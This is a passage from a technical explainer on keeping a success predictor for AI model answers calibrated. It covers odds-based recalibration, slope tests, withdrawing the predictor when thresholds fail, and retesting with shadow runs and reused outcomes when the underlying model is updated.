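Here $p$ is the old probability and $p'$ the new one. Suppose requests with predictions of 90% and 50% now succeed 75% and 25% of the time. Their odds of success have fallen from 9 to 3 and from 1 to 1/3, so dividing all odds by 3 corrects both predictions ($a=-1.1$, $b=1$). If both groups instead succeed 60% of the time, $b$ is 0, and recalibration would give every request the same 60% because the predictor no longer separates the two groups.

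The same question arises for credit-risk models, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a continuous test for a change in the slope $b$ that is unaffected by changes in the overall number of defaults. The operator of a success predictor could use a similar test to find out whether an alarm requires more than a change of level. The test would need outcomes for requests with a wide range of predictions, so audits of accepted requests alone might not be enough.

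A stricter threshold helps only if the predictor can still pick out safer requests. In the running example, every accepted request has a prediction of 0.95, so when failures among them rise to 20%, raising the threshold either changes nothing or rejects them all. The operator then has to withdraw the predictor and send every request to a person, or to a stronger model whose failure rate meets the limit. When mistakes could cause serious harm, the operator should withdraw the predictor before diagnosing the problem.

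The outcomes that set off an alarm tend to exaggerate the problem, because a run of bad luck makes an alarm more likely. A fresh sample gives a fairer estimate of how far off the predictions are. After repairing the predictor, the operator also needs to test it on outcomes that weren't used in the repair, for the same reason that developers test a predictor on held-back questions.

### When the subject model changes

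A model update can suddenly make the predictor inaccurate, even if the requests stay the same. Cao's predictor was overconfident about GPT-5-mini but accurate for most other models, so good results with several models don't guarantee good results with the next. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which studies AI systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, says that a threshold calibrated for one model comes with no guarantee for its replacement, and that earlier sequential tests of failure rates are valid only for one fixed model.

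The operator therefore has to start a new test for each version, but this brings back the problem of repeated checks. If each version's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten versions could reach 40%. Lowering the chance to 0.5% per version keeps the overall chance below 5%, but each test then needs more evidence to raise an alarm.

Collecting the first outcomes before the switch is safer. The operator can run the new version in the background on a random sample of recent requests and mark the answers that the predictor would have accepted. If the first 59 all succeed, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. One failure is a reason to mark more answers, not to reject the version, because a version with a true failure rate of only 2% would fail at least once in 59 answers about 70% of the time.

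When a new version of a model gives exactly the same answer to a request as the old version, the outcome recorded for the old answer still applies. If the two versions give identical answers to 850 of 1,000 audited requests, the operator has to mark only the other 150 new answers to check the predictor against the new version. Reusing outcomes saves much less work when the system is an agent, because agents rarely produce exactly the same result twice.
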